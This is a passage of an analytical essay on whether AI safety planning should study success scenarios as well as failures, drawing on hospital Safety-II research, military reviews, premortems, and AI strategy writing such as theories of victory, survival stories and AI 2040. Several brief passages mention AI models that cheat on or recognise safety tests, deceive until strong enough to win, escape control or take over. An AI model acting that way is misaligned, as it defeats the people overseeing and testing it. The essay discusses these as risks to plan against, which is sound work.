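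The claim is weak as a point of logic. If a safe release requires a working test for deception, then lacking one is a cause of failure, and a complete list of the causes of failure would include it. But nobody has a complete list. The claim is more useful as a claim that an analyst with limited time will notice some valuable actions by studying successes that she would miss by studying failures alone. There is little evidence on this from AI, but there is some from hospitals, an army and psychology laboratories.

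### Learning from ordinary work

*From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015) contrasts two ways of managing safety in hospitals. In Safety-I, managers try to ensure that as few things as possible go wrong, mostly by finding out what failed and fixing it. In Safety-II, they try to ensure that as many things as possible go right, which means studying ordinary work. If a procedure fails once in 10,000 times, a hospital that investigates only failures ignores 9,999 successes it could learn from.

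Hollnagel and colleagues think work usually goes right because staff adjust to conditions the rule writers didn't foresee. An emergency doctor who applied all 50 pages of a guideline to every patient with a headache would have almost no time to treat anyone. Managers who know only the guideline therefore don't know how the department really works.

Verhagen, de Vos and colleagues (2022), in *The problem with making Safety-II work in healthcare*, describe an adjustment that appears only in normal work. An experienced secretary kept a personal checklist for patients who needed their blood-thinning medicine managed around an operation, although this wasn't formally the secretary's job. When a treatment plan looked unusual, the secretary phoned the doctors to ask whether they had intended it. Accident investigators would probably never learn of this check, because when it worked there was no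 accident. A hospital that replaced the secretary with booking software could lose a safeguard its managers didn't know about. Verhagen and colleagues call the example anecdotal, and it can't show how common such safeguards are.

Hollnagel and colleagues believe that success and failure come from the same everyday adjustments, which occasionally combine badly. They attribute to Safety-I the belief that the two have different causes. On their view, successes are worth studying because nobody can interpret a failure without knowing what normally happens.

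Suppose nurses take a shortcut on 900 of 1,000 shifts, and patients come to harm on ten shifts, including nine when nurses took the shortcut. An investigator who reads only the ten incident reports will find the shortcut in 90% of them and may ban it. But harm occurred on 1% of shifts with the shortcut and 1% of shifts without it, so these figures give no reason to think a ban would help.

### Leveson's criticism

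Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks Safety-I is a caricature. In *Safety III* (2020), she writes that in 40 years she had never met an engineer who believed designers could foresee everything, and that engineers have long tried to prevent accidents before they happen. She calls Safety-II "a giant step backward", particularly if it takes resources from methods that work better. In *Debates and politics in safety science* (2021), Haavik notes that hardly anyone outside the Safety-II community uses the label "Safety-I", which supports Leveson's complaint that it doesn't describe a position people hold.

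Leveson's alternative is to study hazards, meaning states of a system that can lead to a loss. For example, a nurse might connect a feeding tube to a line meant for medicine. Engineers can see this danger in the design and make connectors that don't fit each other, without waiting for a death or studying thousands of correct connections. AI researchers do something similar when they write threat models, which are accounts of how a catastrophe would come about. They already look ahead, so they have less to gain from Safety-II than a hospital that only investigates accidents.

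Leveson (2026), in *Safety-III*, adds that increasing the number of things that go right may not reduce the number that go wrong. A chemical plant can meet its production quota every day while releasing more toxic waste. She also warns that success makes people overconfident. After a long period without accidents, they believe the risk has fallen even though it hasn't changed.

This is a strong objection to treating a record of success as proof of safety. If a model behaves well in 10,000 independent tests, its developers can be 95% confident that it fails less than about three times in 10,000 under the same conditions, but they have learned much less about conditions they didn't test. The objection is weaker against studying how a success came about. The secretary's checklist gives the hospital a practice to adopt, even though it doesn't show that the hospital is safe. Leveson herself wants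 organisations to monitor systems in normal operation, to check whether the designers' assumptions still hold.

Supporters of Safety-II mostly reply that hospitals need both approaches. Verhagen and colleagues recommend checklists and standard procedures for repeatable work, and more freedom to adapt when work is unpredictable, such as when treating patients with several interacting illnesses. Hollnagel and colleagues also call the approaches complementary, and accept that familiar methods can deal with most adverse events. Leveson finds this frustrating, because Hollnagel spends about 200 pages of his 2014 book attacking existing practices before recommending that people keep using them.

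Haavik reports another criticism, that Safety-II turns back into Safety-I as soon as someone defines success. If a successful operation is one without an infection, then more successes and fewer infections are the same goal. The criticism removes much of the difference between the definitions, but even with the same goal, managers can learn different things from watching normal operations than from investigating infections.

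A more serious problem for AI safety is that Hollnagel and colleagues advise people to choose which events to study by frequency rather than severity. They argue that frequent events are easier to understand and that many small improvements add up. This is sensible for delays in an emergency department but poor advice for a catastrophe that could happen only once, because no number of small improvements elsewhere would make up for it. Aven (2022), in *A risk science perspective on the discussion concerning Safety I, Safety II*, finds that the literature on these approaches contains little about risk, although people need risk analysis to decide which approach suits their situation.

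### Results in hospitals

Few researchers have measured whether learning from success makes patients safer. Birkeli, Lindahl and colleagues (2025), in *Strategies and tools to learn from work that goes well*, searched eight databases in February 2023 and found 22 articles describing 16 tools, five of which nobody had evaluated. Most of the studies assessed whether a tool gave insight into everyday work or improved staff wellbeing, and few looked at what happened to patients.

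The best-known tool is Learning from Excellence, in which staff report good work by their colleagues. At one British children's intensive care unit, 93% of those surveyed agreed that such reports could improve morale and 87% that they could improve care, though these figures measure staff opinion rather than any change in morale or care.

A later project in children's intensive care used the reports to praise staff who prescribed antibiotics well, and the unit's use of antimicrobial drugs fell by 6.5%. Drug use is a more useful measure, but the project didn't test whether studying success reveals anything new, because the unit already knew what good prescribing looked like. It was rewarding a known practice, which can still be worthwhile.

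The "Save of the month" project comes closer. Staff on a British acute medical unit chose a case that had gone well, asked why, and tried to make the same things happen more reliably. The unit reported that its rate of cardiac arrests more than halved. But Birkeli and colleagues give the earlier rate per hundred and the later one per thousand, so the size of the fall is unclear. As part of the project, staff also tested other safety measures in daily briefings, so it is hard to attribute the fall to the study of successes alone.

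The evidence for Safety-II is weak, but learning from failure may not have strong evidence behind it either. Carson-Stevens, Donaldson and Sheikh note in *The Rise of Patient Safety-II* (2018) that relatively few evaluations show convincing reductions in harm, despite major investment in patient safety.

### Soldiers who reviewed their successes

Ellis and Davidi (2005) tested the claim more directly in *After-Event Reviews*, on 98 soldiers from two companies of an elite Israeli unit. In each navigation exercise, a soldier memorised a route and walked it alone, trying to reach about five points quickly without looking at a map. A commander then reviewed the exercise with him for about 15 minutes.

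These reviews normally covered only mistakes. In the second week of the course, one company continued to review only mistakes while the other reviewed both failures and successes. The reviews took about the same time in both companies, so the experiment compared two ways of dividing a fixed amount of effort. The table shows average scores, based mainly on how many points the soldiers found and how fast they were.

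| Exercise | Reviewed failures only | Reviewed failures and successes |
|---|---|---|
| First after the change | 54.4 | 46.4 |
| Second | 65.7 | 63.9 |
| Third | 71.3 | 76.4 |

The soldiers who reviewed both successes and failures improved by 30 points, and the others by 17. The kind of review accounted for about 5% of the variation in improvement (eta squared = 0.049). If the kind of review made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear about 5.5% of the time. That is just outside the conventional 5% limit, although Ellis and Davidi treated the result as significant.

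The design was also weak. The army wouldn't let the researchers assign soldiers to reviews individually, so each company received one kind. The companies had different commanders and trained a week apart, and either difference could have affected the scores. The company that improved more had started lower, so it had more room to improve. That doesn't explain why it finished ahead, but its lead was only five points, and the standard deviation of scores within each company was about 19 to 26 points.

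Interviews with ten soldiers from each company suggest how the new reviews might have helped. Before the change, soldiers named about seven causes for a failure and four for a success. A week later, those who had reviewed their successes named about seven causes for a success as well, and more of these concerned planning and study. Soldiers in the other company still named four, but named seven after they switched to the new reviews. The researchers counted causes without checking whether they were correct, so a longer list may not mean better understanding.

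The army also refused to let any group review only successes, so the experiment gives some support to reviewing successes as well as failures, but none to reviewing successes instead of failures. In a later laboratory experiment, Ellis, Mendel and Nir (2006) found that people who had succeeded at a task learned most from reviewing what they had done wrong, while people who had failed benefited from reviewing either their mistakes or their correct actions. Studying a success may therefore be useful partly because it can reveal errors that luck concealed. A laboratory whose model passes a safety test could, for example, check whether the model passed only because it recognised the test.

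### Imagining success and failure

Soldiers can review exercises they have completed, but an AI far more capable than people has not arrived yet, so researchers have to imagine how its arrival went. In 1989 the psychologists Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people gave more reasons for an imagined event when they were told that it had definitely happened than when its outcome was uncertain. Whether the event was set in the past or the future made little difference.

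The psychologist Gary Klein used experiments from 1989 to support the premortem, an exercise in which a team imagines that its plan has failed and each member writes down why. Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability to identify the correct reasons for future outcomes by 30%. But the experiments measured the number and kind of reasons people gave, not whether they were correct. They also support imagining that a plan has succeeded as much as imagining that it has failed.

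In 2010 Klein, Beth Veinott and Sterling Wiggins asked 178 people to assess a university's plan for a flu epidemic. A premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than other methods did, including listing its pros and cons. Lower confidence is useful if a team is overconfident, as people usually are about their own plans. But the study doesn't show that the premortem led to a better plan, and a premortem might lead a team that is already too pessimistic to abandon a good one.

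Imagining success may also make people less likely to achieve it. In a 1991 study, Gabriele Oettingen and Thomas Wadden followed 25 women through a year-long weight-loss programme. Women who expected to succeed lost more weight, but those with the most positive daydreams about the result lost about 11 kilograms less than those with more negative ones. The study was small, and the daydreams may not have caused the difference. In later experiments, however, Oettingen and Heather Kappes found that asking people to fantasise about an ideal future left them with less energy.

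Oettingen's remedy is mental contrasting, in which people imagine the future they want and then the main obstacle to it. In her experiments, this increased commitment among people who had a good chance of success and reduced it among those who didn't. Both effects are helpful to a planner dividing scarce effort. But the experiments concern individuals' motivation, and a laboratory with deadlines and managers may respond differently. The cautious lesson is that anyone who describes a path to success should also write down what could block each step.

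### Did hopeful visions change anything?

In backcasting, people describe a future they want, then work backwards to the steps that would produce it. In 2011 Jaco Quist, Wil Thissen and Philip Vergragt published a study of three Dutch backcasting projects, five to ten years after they had taken place. Two, on alternatives to meat and on combining several uses of rural land, had led to substantial further work by researchers, companies or public bodies. The third, on sustainable eating at home, had led to little.

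Even the two more successful projects had produced only promising niches and had not changed how the country ate or used its land. They also had committed champions and institutional support, and might have achieved as much without backcasting. The study covered three projects and had no comparison group, so it shows that action can follow backcasting but can't establish how often backcasting causes it.

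The Mont Fleur scenarios in South Africa are a more famous example. In 1991 and 1992, as apartheid was ending, 22 politicians, activists, academics and business people met near Cape Town to discuss the country's next ten years. Adam Kahane, a scenario planner from Shell, led the meetings. The group described four futures. In "Ostrich", the white government avoided a negotiated settlement. In "Lame Duck", a long transition left a weak government that satisfied nobody. In "Icarus", a popular new government spent more than it could afford and the economy crashed. In "Flight of the Flamingos", the hopeful scenario, a representative government adopted sustainable policies and everyone rose slowly together.

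Some participants in the Mont Fleur meetings later held powerful positions, including Trevor Manuel, who became finance minister. Manuel thought the meetings had indirectly led to the cautious economic policy that the government adopted in 1996. But foreign investors, South African businesses and international lenders were pressing for caution too, and the collapse of the Soviet Union had weakened the case for central planning. Nobody can observe what Manuel and his colleagues would have done without the meetings. People who agreed to attend may also have been more open to compromise from the start.

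Crediting the hopeful scenario specifically is even harder. In 1999 Tito Mboweni, another participant, who was about to become governor of the central bank, reassured an audience that South Africa was not Icarus, so he was drawing on the warning rather than the hopeful scenario. The flamingos may have given people a goal and Icarus a danger to avoid on the way, but the group produced both, so its experience can't show that either would have worked alone.

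### The problem of selection

Studying only successes can't show what distinguishes them from failures. Suppose an analyst looks at 20 successful projects and finds that 16 held weekly safety reviews. If 64 of 80 failed projects held them too, the success rate was 20% with or without the reviews. If only 16 of the failed projects held them, the success rate was 50% with the reviews and about 6% without. The analyst would see the same 16 projects in either case and might recommend weekly reviews to everyone.

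An analyst who studies only failures makes the same mistake, as the example of the nurses' shortcut shows. The objection therefore rules out replacing the study of failure with the study of success, but it supports studying them together. Even a full comparison of successes and failures doesn't prove causation, since well-run projects may hold more reviews and succeed for other reasons, though it does eliminate explanations that apply equally to both groups.

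AI researchers can already compare successes with failures on a small scale. If three of twelve training runs produce a model that cheats on its tests, comparing them with the other nine may show which differences in training mattered. Researchers can't do this for a catastrophe or for the lasting success of a plan to prevent one, because neither has happened. So a success path offers ideas that researchers still have to test.

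Researchers can partly check a success path by writing a failure scenario that contains the same actions. Suppose the path depends on companies sharing their safety research. If researchers can easily describe a world in which companies share it and catastrophe still follows, sharing isn't enough, and comparing the two stories may reveal another necessary step, such as giving a government the ability to delay an unsafe release. Researchers could then judge whether their work would make that step more likely.

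The evidence doesn't support the claim that success has different causes from failure, a claim that Hollnagel and colleagues also reject. It modestly supports the narrower claim that people who study only failures overlook useful safeguards and misjudge which practices are dangerous. A team that spends all its planning time on threat models therefore has some reason to spend part of it on paths to success and their obstacles. No experiment described here shows how much time that should be.

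## What have success scenarios for AI contributed?

AI researchers have written two main kinds of success scenarios: some list the ways humanity might survive, and others describe a single good future in detail. A fair test of each is whether it suggests an action that a threat model would have missed. For example, if the danger is an AI that escapes human control, better monitoring is the obvious remedy, so a story in which monitoring prevents this adds no new action. An action is new if someone who lists dangers and looks for a remedy to each would probably overlook it, or would reject it because it seems to make one of the dangers worse.

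### Theories of victory

A theory of victory describes a secure end state and a way to reach it. In 2024 Convergence Analysis argued that people working on AI governance should aim for such a state instead of addressing each threat separately. It compared them to chess beginners, who often find it easier to learn one sound arrangement of pieces than to memorise every trap an opponent might set.

The end state must be secure, meaning that the risk of an AI catastrophe becomes negligible and stays that way. Even a small risk adds up if it persists. Convergence Analysis wants the expected time to failure to be at least several hundred years. Even an expected time of 1,000 years, if the annual risk is constant, leaves a nearly 10% chance of catastrophe within a century. The end state must also leave people free to change course, so a safe but permanently mediocre future would not qualify.

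A strategy for reaching a success scenario has to be plausible and tell people what to do. Persuading every company to stop voluntarily isn't plausible, and hoping for an unexpected technical barrier gives people nothing to do. Since nobody knows how hard alignment is, a good theory of victory will probably be a set of conditional plans, one for each scenario.

Convergence Analysis compares three end states. In a moratorium, governments agree to stop AI development beyond some threshold and enforce the limit by controlling access to computing power. The world would be safe for as long as the agreement held, and people could lift it once they had good safeguards, but every country would have a strong reason to cheat. Under an "AI leviathan", a single well-controlled AI, or an agency equipped with one, prevents anyone else from building a rival. In defensive acceleration, governments and companies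 speed up technologies that favour defenders, such as better cybersecurity, and hold back those that favour attackers. It is often hard to tell in advance which side a technology will favour, and companies seeking profit have little reason to try.

Convergence Analysis would reject the leviathan if its chance of having bad goals were higher than a moratorium's chance of succeeding without it. If all failures were equally bad, the leviathan's chance of having bad goals should instead be compared with the moratorium's chance of failing. Suppose the leviathan has a 40% chance of having bad goals and an ordinary moratorium has a 30% chance of success. The rule rejects the leviathan, although its 60% chance of working is twice the moratorium's. In practice, a failed leviathan is probably worse than a failed moratorium, because people might get a second attempt at a moratorium.

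The leviathan scenario has a precedent in the philosopher Bertrand Russell's 1945 suggestion that the United States use its temporary monopoly on nuclear weapons to impose disarmament on other countries, fighting one or two short wars if necessary. Einstein rejected such a preventive war because he thought even a victory would leave western Europe in ruins and require generations of policing the Soviet Union. A desirable end state can make a terrible strategy look acceptable, which is a good reason to judge the two separately.

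The most useful addition is the requirement that people stay able to change course. Someone worried only about rogue AI might see little wrong with a leviathan that reliably prevents it. Convergence Analysis also recommends checking whether an action that helps one theory of victory harms another. When no theory is clearly best, it favours actions that help several, such as raising public awareness and strengthening governance organisations.

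### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's *AI Survival Stories* starts from an argument with two premises: that AI will become extremely powerful, and that if it does, it will destroy humanity. If humanity survives for the next few thousand years, at least one premise must be false, and the paper describes two ways each could fail.

| Survival story | What saves humanity | Main obstacle | Suggested action |
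|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Nobody can build extremely powerful AI | Rapid progress, with great talent and money behind it | Work on lesser harms, such as misinformation |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans it | Countries and companies are in a race | Use accidents to win support for a ban |
| Alignment | Powerful AIs have no goal that leads them to destroy humanity | Competition for resources and control | Improve alignment methods and treat AIs as partners |
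| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous AIs | Small risks add up over thousands of years | Build tools for detection and shutdown |

To estimate the risk, Cappelen and colleagues treat the stories as four layers of protection. They multiply the chance that the first layer fails by the chance that the second fails if the first has, and so on through the fourth. If each layer has a 50% chance of working when needed, the risk of destruction is 6.25%. If each has a 10% chance, the risk is 66%, and if each has a 90% chance, it is one in 10,000. Someone who favours alignment might give the layers, in the order of the table, a 10%, 20%, 50% and 40% chance of working, which makes the risk 21.6%.

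The calculation shows how much an optimist has to believe. If there is an 80% chance that one of the two plateaus holds, the total risk is below 5% only if alignment or oversight has more than a 75% chance of working when neither plateau holds.

The same figures can guide effort, but differently from the success curve, which compares rival scenarios of which only one can be true. The four layers all protect the same world, and each matters only if the others fail. If an hour of work raises any layer's log-odds of working by the same amount, its benefit is proportional to that layer's chance of working, so the hour does the most good at the layer most likely to work. For the person who favours alignment, an hour spent on alignment does two and a half times as much good as an hour spent on winning a ban. This would change if the same effort raised the odds of a ban much more. Almost no amount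 of safety research could make a technical plateau more likely.

Multiplying the layers' chances of failure is safe only if each chance is estimated on the assumption that the earlier layers have failed. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) argues that people with no idea how reliable the layers are should expect a higher risk than they might first think, because the layers are related. For example, suppose all four share one unknown reliability, equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. The first layer has a 50% chance of failing. If it does fail, the others are probably weak too, so the second, third and fourth layers have a 67%, 75% and 80% chance of failing, given that all the layers before them have failed. The total risk is then 20%, not the 6.25% found by multiplying 50% by itself for four layers.

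Dung points out a missing story, in which many superhuman AIs prevent one another from taking over. Overlooking a way to survive makes the risk look too high, and listing ways to be destroyed has the opposite problem. Dung therefore suggests using survival stories for an upper estimate of the risk and destruction stories for a lower one. If the upper estimate is 20% and the lower one is 30%, at least one must be wrong. Being able to check for such errors is a good reason to use success and failure scenarios together.

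In their replies to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept the extra story but doubt that leaving it out raised their estimates much. Svarc (2025) objects in *Defending Alignment* that they never showed that powerful AIs would come into destructive conflict with humanity, since countries have conflicting goals and seldom annihilate each other. Cappelen and colleagues reply that countries deter one another because their power is roughly comparable, and that people may have no way to deter an AI vastly stronger than they are.

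### Learning to use an accident

The alignment and oversight stories mostly recommend work that a threat model would recommend anyway. The story about a ban leads Cappelen and colleagues to a less obvious proposal, "accident leveraging", which means working to turn an accident or a near miss into a ban on dangerous research. They imagine that in 2030 a safety technique stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody restrains AI development, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the technique and destroys humanity. Preventing accidents can therefore remove the events that would have persuaded people to stop.

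The historical evidence on whether accidents stop or slow a technology is mixed. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, and nuclear accidents made reactors harder to build, but car crashes kill over a million people a year and have not led to a ban on cars. Cappelen and colleagues expect an AI accident to have more effect if it is large, if an AI clearly caused it, and if developers couldn't have avoided it with a small adjustment.

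An accident that prompts action in time may never happen. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Peder Skjelbred note that companies could dismiss a small accident as a glitch, while a very large one might come too late. A deceptive model might also behave well until it was strong enough to win. Vredenburgh adds that some dangers build up gradually, as the weaknesses in the banking system did before the financial crisis. Such a system withstands every shock until it reaches a tipping point, so there may be no useful warning. She suggests regular tests of how well society would cope with AI failures, similar to central banks' stress tests.

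Vredenburgh also objects on moral grounds that a regulator who keeps safety rules weak in the hope of an accident is using the victims as a means to help other people. Cappelen and colleagues reply that they want to make use of accidents, not cause them. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because they wrote in their original paper that supporters of accident leveraging may have reason to prefer liability after an accident to licensing beforehand, partly because licensing prevents more accidents. The defensible version of their idea is to keep preventing accidents while preparing a response to any that still happen.

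Sterri and Skjelbred would use job losses instead. They argue that if AI replaced workers fast enough, angry labour movements in many countries might force governments to ban further research. In the short run, this plan could mean opposing measures that help displaced workers, such as income support. They concede that mass unemployment could also strengthen authoritarian parties or give skilled people a motive to misuse AI. The harm to workers is far more certain than the ban. Cappelen and colleagues know of no case in which fear for jobs permanently ended automation in a whole field, and they note that discontented American workers have little influence over Chinese policy. An AI on which much of the economy depended would also be harder to ban.

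### Success without a breakthrough

In a more modest kind of success story, AI at roughly human level turns out to be fairly easy to align, and no treaty or brilliant discovery is needed. Mostly for commercial reasons, companies train some models to look for faults in others and try hard to break their own systems before release. Well-behaved AIs soon outnumber dangerous ones. They then help people find an alignment method that works on stronger systems, produce a demonstration of danger that convinces governments, or patch so many security holes that a rogue AI has no systems left to break into.

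Luck alone isn't a theory of victory by Convergence Analysis's standard, because it isn't a plan anyone can follow, but this story still affects priorities. Someone who believes that only a miracle can help will put everything into buying time or finding geniuses, while someone who believes the outcome could easily go either way will also value good communication, competent security staff and a decent reputation with regulators. A poor relationship with a regulator could decide whether anyone acts on researchers' findings, though few researchers would list it as a threat model.

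The story's weakest point is the step from human-level AI to something much stronger. If that step takes only a few months, the helpful AIs may have little time to do their work, and methods that relied on people judging the results may stop working. People could also use the story as an excuse for doing nothing special. The story supports broad, ordinary effort, which is almost the opposite of relying entirely on one unlikely possibility.

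### Writing out the whole story

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote the scenario in *AI 2027* one period at a time, without aiming for a particular ending. After finishing the first ending, "race", they wrote a more hopeful "slowdown" branch from roughly the same premises. This is a sensible design because when two stories share their premises, the point where they diverge shows which decisions the writers think matter, though it can't show whether they are right about the consequences.

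Kokotajlo and colleagues said that *AI 2027* was an attempt at accurate prediction, not a recommendation. The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, now summarizes it as predicting either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. The team evidently doesn't count survival alone as success, and *AI 2040* describes what they would prefer.

In that scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race. All AI research becomes public, dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, and several of them advance slowly together. The countries also deliberately accept "mutually assured compute destruction", a form of deterrence aimed at computing power. Publishing the research helps countries that have agreed to slow down check whether their rivals are doing so. This is the most surprising part of the scenario, because a planner worried about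 terrorists or thieves would want AI research kept secret.

The AI Futures Project believes that most AI policy proposals fail "scenario scrutiny", meaning that anyone who tries to describe in detail how a proposal succeeds will discover gaps or unpleasant side effects. For example, if a proposal says that inspectors will visit every large data centre, a writer describing the first year has to decide who appoints the inspectors, what happens when a country refuses to admit one, and whether a company can move its work somewhere they won't look. Larsen (2026) writes in *Plan A* that nobody has publicly worked through a rival proposal in nearly as much depth, and asks for competing scenarios.

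Describing a scenario in detail doesn't make its first step more likely. The AI Futures Project predicts what would follow the agreement, not the agreement itself. *AI 2040* can therefore help a government judge whether such a deal would be worth having, but it provides little evidence that a deal is coming. The moratorium scenario has the same weakness, as does any version of defensive acceleration that depends on countries jointly slowing down dangerous work.

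### Remedies that conflict

The computer scientist Boaz Barak starts from failure instead. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, he considers misuse, misaligned AI, a seizure of power by a few people, and the rise of authoritarian countries. He thinks the most likely route to a very bad outcome is a "hot mess", in which many smaller failures combine.

Barak's main concern is that a remedy for one failure can make another worse. Restricting powerful models to governments and trusted companies may stop a terrorist from using them, but it also gives those governments and companies an advantage over everyone else. Distributing the models widely has the opposite effects. Suppose restrictions would cut the risk of catastrophic misuse from 10% to 6% but raise the risk of a seizure of power from 5% to 10%. If the two disasters are equally bad and can't both happen, an analyst who studied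 only misuse would recommend the restrictions even though they raise the total risk from 15% to 16%.

A success scenario should deal with this better, because the same world has to survive every danger. Its writer can't propose secrecy in one chapter and openness in another without explaining how they fit together. Barak was pleasantly surprised that *AI 2040* combined a slowdown with open research and wide access to AI, since people usually assume that a pause requires central control. He still worries that a pause could protect the companies already in the lead, and that very intrusive inspections could themselves concentrate power.

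A success scenario rules out only the dangers its writer counts as failure. Cappelen and colleagues count extinction, near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as destruction, but they don't count AI control of government that leaves people free in their personal lives. A small group of people could also take power in a world that had avoided all those disasters. Barak noticed the conflict between remedies by considering several failures together. Treating threats one at a time is a mistake that people can avoid whether they start from success or from failure.

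Comparing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be more useful than studying either kind alone. In one of Barak's examples, terrorists use AI in an attack that falls short of catastrophe, and the American government panics and withdraws new models from public use. Development continues in secret inside companies and the military, China begins a secret programme too, and eventually one side is tempted to strike first. Cappelen and colleagues hope that a similar shock would lead to a ban that saves humanity. The outcome depends on whether the restrictions cover the development of AI or only its release, and whether rival countries also accept them. Officials could prepare for both questions before such a shock, when they would have more time to think.

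### Vague and self-serving stories

Some success stories leave out the difficult part. Convergence Analysis admits that its leviathan is underspecified. It doesn't know who should build one, or how the builders would ensure that the leviathan served everyone's interests. Likewise, "researchers solve alignment" may be a true description of a good future, but it doesn't help a researcher choose which experiment to run next.

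Success stories can also favour the people who tell them. Russell's plan would have put his country's closest ally in charge of the world. The AI Futures Project guesses that the heads of leading AI companies keep going partly because each expects to use enormous power more responsibly than rivals would. Barak, who works at OpenAI, argues that companies should keep releasing their best models widely, which is how OpenAI makes money. The AI Futures Project has spent a year on its own plan and would like others to adopt it. This is a reason to ask who gains power in each story and whether a rival would accept the same ending, though it doesn't refute the arguments.

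Convergence Analysis encourages people to publish their theories of victory. Publishing a plan is a useful test of whether it can work when everyone knows about it. The plan in *AI 2040* could work under those conditions, and public knowledge would make its inspections work better. Sterri and Skjelbred acknowledge that their plan might fail if the public learned that some safety advocates were speeding up job losses to provoke a backlash.

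### Which levers are new?

Most of the actions in these stories are responses to threat models, restated in positive terms. Alignment, monitoring and shutdown systems are the standard answers to loss of control, and defensive technology is the standard answer to misuse. Barak, who started from failure scenarios, recommends defensive technology too. Even a treaty between the United States and China could come from a threat model in which companies neglect safety to win a race.

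Treating AIs well is a partial exception. It follows from a threat model in which AIs fight people over resources or freedom, but someone who thinks of a dangerous AI as a faulty machine would probably never consider it. It would reduce the risk only if AIs have interests that people can satisfy with acceptable sacrifices, and Cappelen and colleagues offer no evidence about how large those sacrifices would be.

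The clearer contributions from success scenarios are three tasks. The first is to prepare a ban before an accident creates demand for one. People working from a list of threats tend to omit this because the list includes accidents only as harms. The second is to open research so that rivals can check on each other, which people working from such a list may advise against because openness helps thieves. The third is to decide how people could later lift a ban or correct an enforcer. A list of threats doesn't include this because it covers only the period before the danger has passed.

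These actions are mostly political, so they matter more to governments and funders than to someone choosing between two alignment techniques. The main exception is verification. A treaty that allows some uses of AI and forbids others needs inspectors who can tell them apart, and Barak warns that a developer might disguise the training of a new model as ordinary use of an old one. A researcher who thinks only about misaligned models may never encounter this problem, because the deception comes from people.

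## Should effort go to averting disaster or to improving the futures that avoid it?

Many success scenarios for AI end once humanity is out of danger. But a world that avoids catastrophe could still turn out mediocre or even terrible, and some people think that improving such worlds deserves as much effort as making them more likely. The philosopher William MacAskill and his colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation, made this case in a series of essays. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) starts from a product:

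expected value ≈ *S* × *F*

*S*, for surviving, is the chance that no disaster this century destroys nearly all of the future's value. Such disasters include human extinction and a takeover by an AI with worthless goals, even if it left some people alive. *F*, for flourishing, is the average value of the future if humanity avoids such disasters, as a share of the best future it could realistically achieve.

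### Points of survival and points of value

Suppose *S* is 90% and *F* is 20%. One more percentage point of survival adds 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002 to the expected value, while one more point of value adds 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, or 4.5 times as much. The ranking reverses for a pessimist who puts *S* at 20% and *F* at 50%, because a point of survival then adds 0.005 and a point of value adds 0.002.

Points of value may be harder to gain than points of survival, though. If a year of work could add either one point of survival or a tenth of a point of value, the planner in the first example should work on survival, which would add 0.002 instead of 0.0009. She could also treat *F* as the chance of a great future and assume that effort moves the log-odds of both factors equally. The gain from working on a factor *p* is then proportional to *p*(1 − *p*) times the other factor, and the gain from value is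 larger than the gain from survival by a factor of (1 − *F*)/(1 − *S*), which is 8. So she should work on value unless its log-odds are more than eight times harder to move.

Forethought guesses that the shortfall in *F* is a problem roughly 100 times as large as the shortfall in *S*, and that work on it is 10 to 100 times more neglected but also 10 to 100 times less tractable. If the differences in neglectedness and tractability cancel out, as Forethought suggests, work on *F* should be about 100 times as good as work on *S*. Yet Forethought concludes only that the two are at least comparable. This caution is sensible because nobody has measured how tractable work on *F* is. *Introducing Better Futures* calls tractability the strongest argument against Forethought's position.

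Survival work may also tend to save worse worlds. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and an *F* of 19%, or badly run, with a 38% risk and an *F* of 1%. The average *F* is 10%. But 95% of catastrophes happen in the badly run world, so the average *F* in the worlds that survival work would save is only 1.9%. Forethought infers that survival work is worth about a fifth of what the 10% average suggests. This assumes that the work prevents the same proportion of catastrophes in both worlds. If it instead cut the risk by one percentage point in each, the relevant average would still be 10%.

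### How narrow is the target?

The case for working on value depends on *F* being low. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse imagine a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live happily, freely and peacefully on a restored Earth, or beyond it if they choose. They argue that even this world might achieve only a small fraction of the value possible. Its inhabitants might, for example, mistreat huge numbers of digital minds or leave almost all of the universe unused.

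Their explanation is that a future's value may be the product of several factors, so one serious flaw removes most of it. A future that scores 100% on four factors and 10% on a fifth is worth 10%. If a future's scores on five factors are independent and each is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, the average score is 50% but the average value is only about 3%.

The way MacAskill and Moorhouse measure value makes the argument less persuasive. They count a future as worth less than half of the best one if a coin toss between the best future and extinction would be preferable to it. Many people would refuse to give up the common-sense utopia for that coin toss. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that their view isn't intuitively obvious, but reply that the alternatives also have problems. If value is proportional to the resources a civilisation uses well, one that filled the Milky Way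 would achieve about one part in 20 billion of what is possible. If value has an upper limit, a small civilisation might come close to it, but on many versions of this view a tiny amount of suffering would then cancel much of the good. Someone who still refuses the coin toss should put *F* above 50%. If *S* and *F* are both 90%, raising either by one percentage point adds the same value.

People can also hit a narrow target if they aim at it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are common because engineers design them to fly. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because engineers can see when an aircraft crashes, while people in a comfortable but badly flawed future might never notice what they were missing.

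That is also why Forethought expects the work to stay neglected. Most people don't want to die, so clear evidence of danger should attract money and attention to survival. Few people care as strongly whether their descendants will make a subtle moral mistake. But the same indifference makes progress harder. A foundation can fund alignment research on its own, whereas legal rights for AIs or rules for dividing resources in space would need governments to agree. David Manheim (2025) argues in *...but is increasing the value of futures tractable?* that such work is significantly less tractable than reducing existential risk, because long-term change is complex and we lack evidence about it. Forethought answers that research on AI takeover also looked hopeless a decade ago, though that is only one encouraging example.

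### Is the outcome already fixed?

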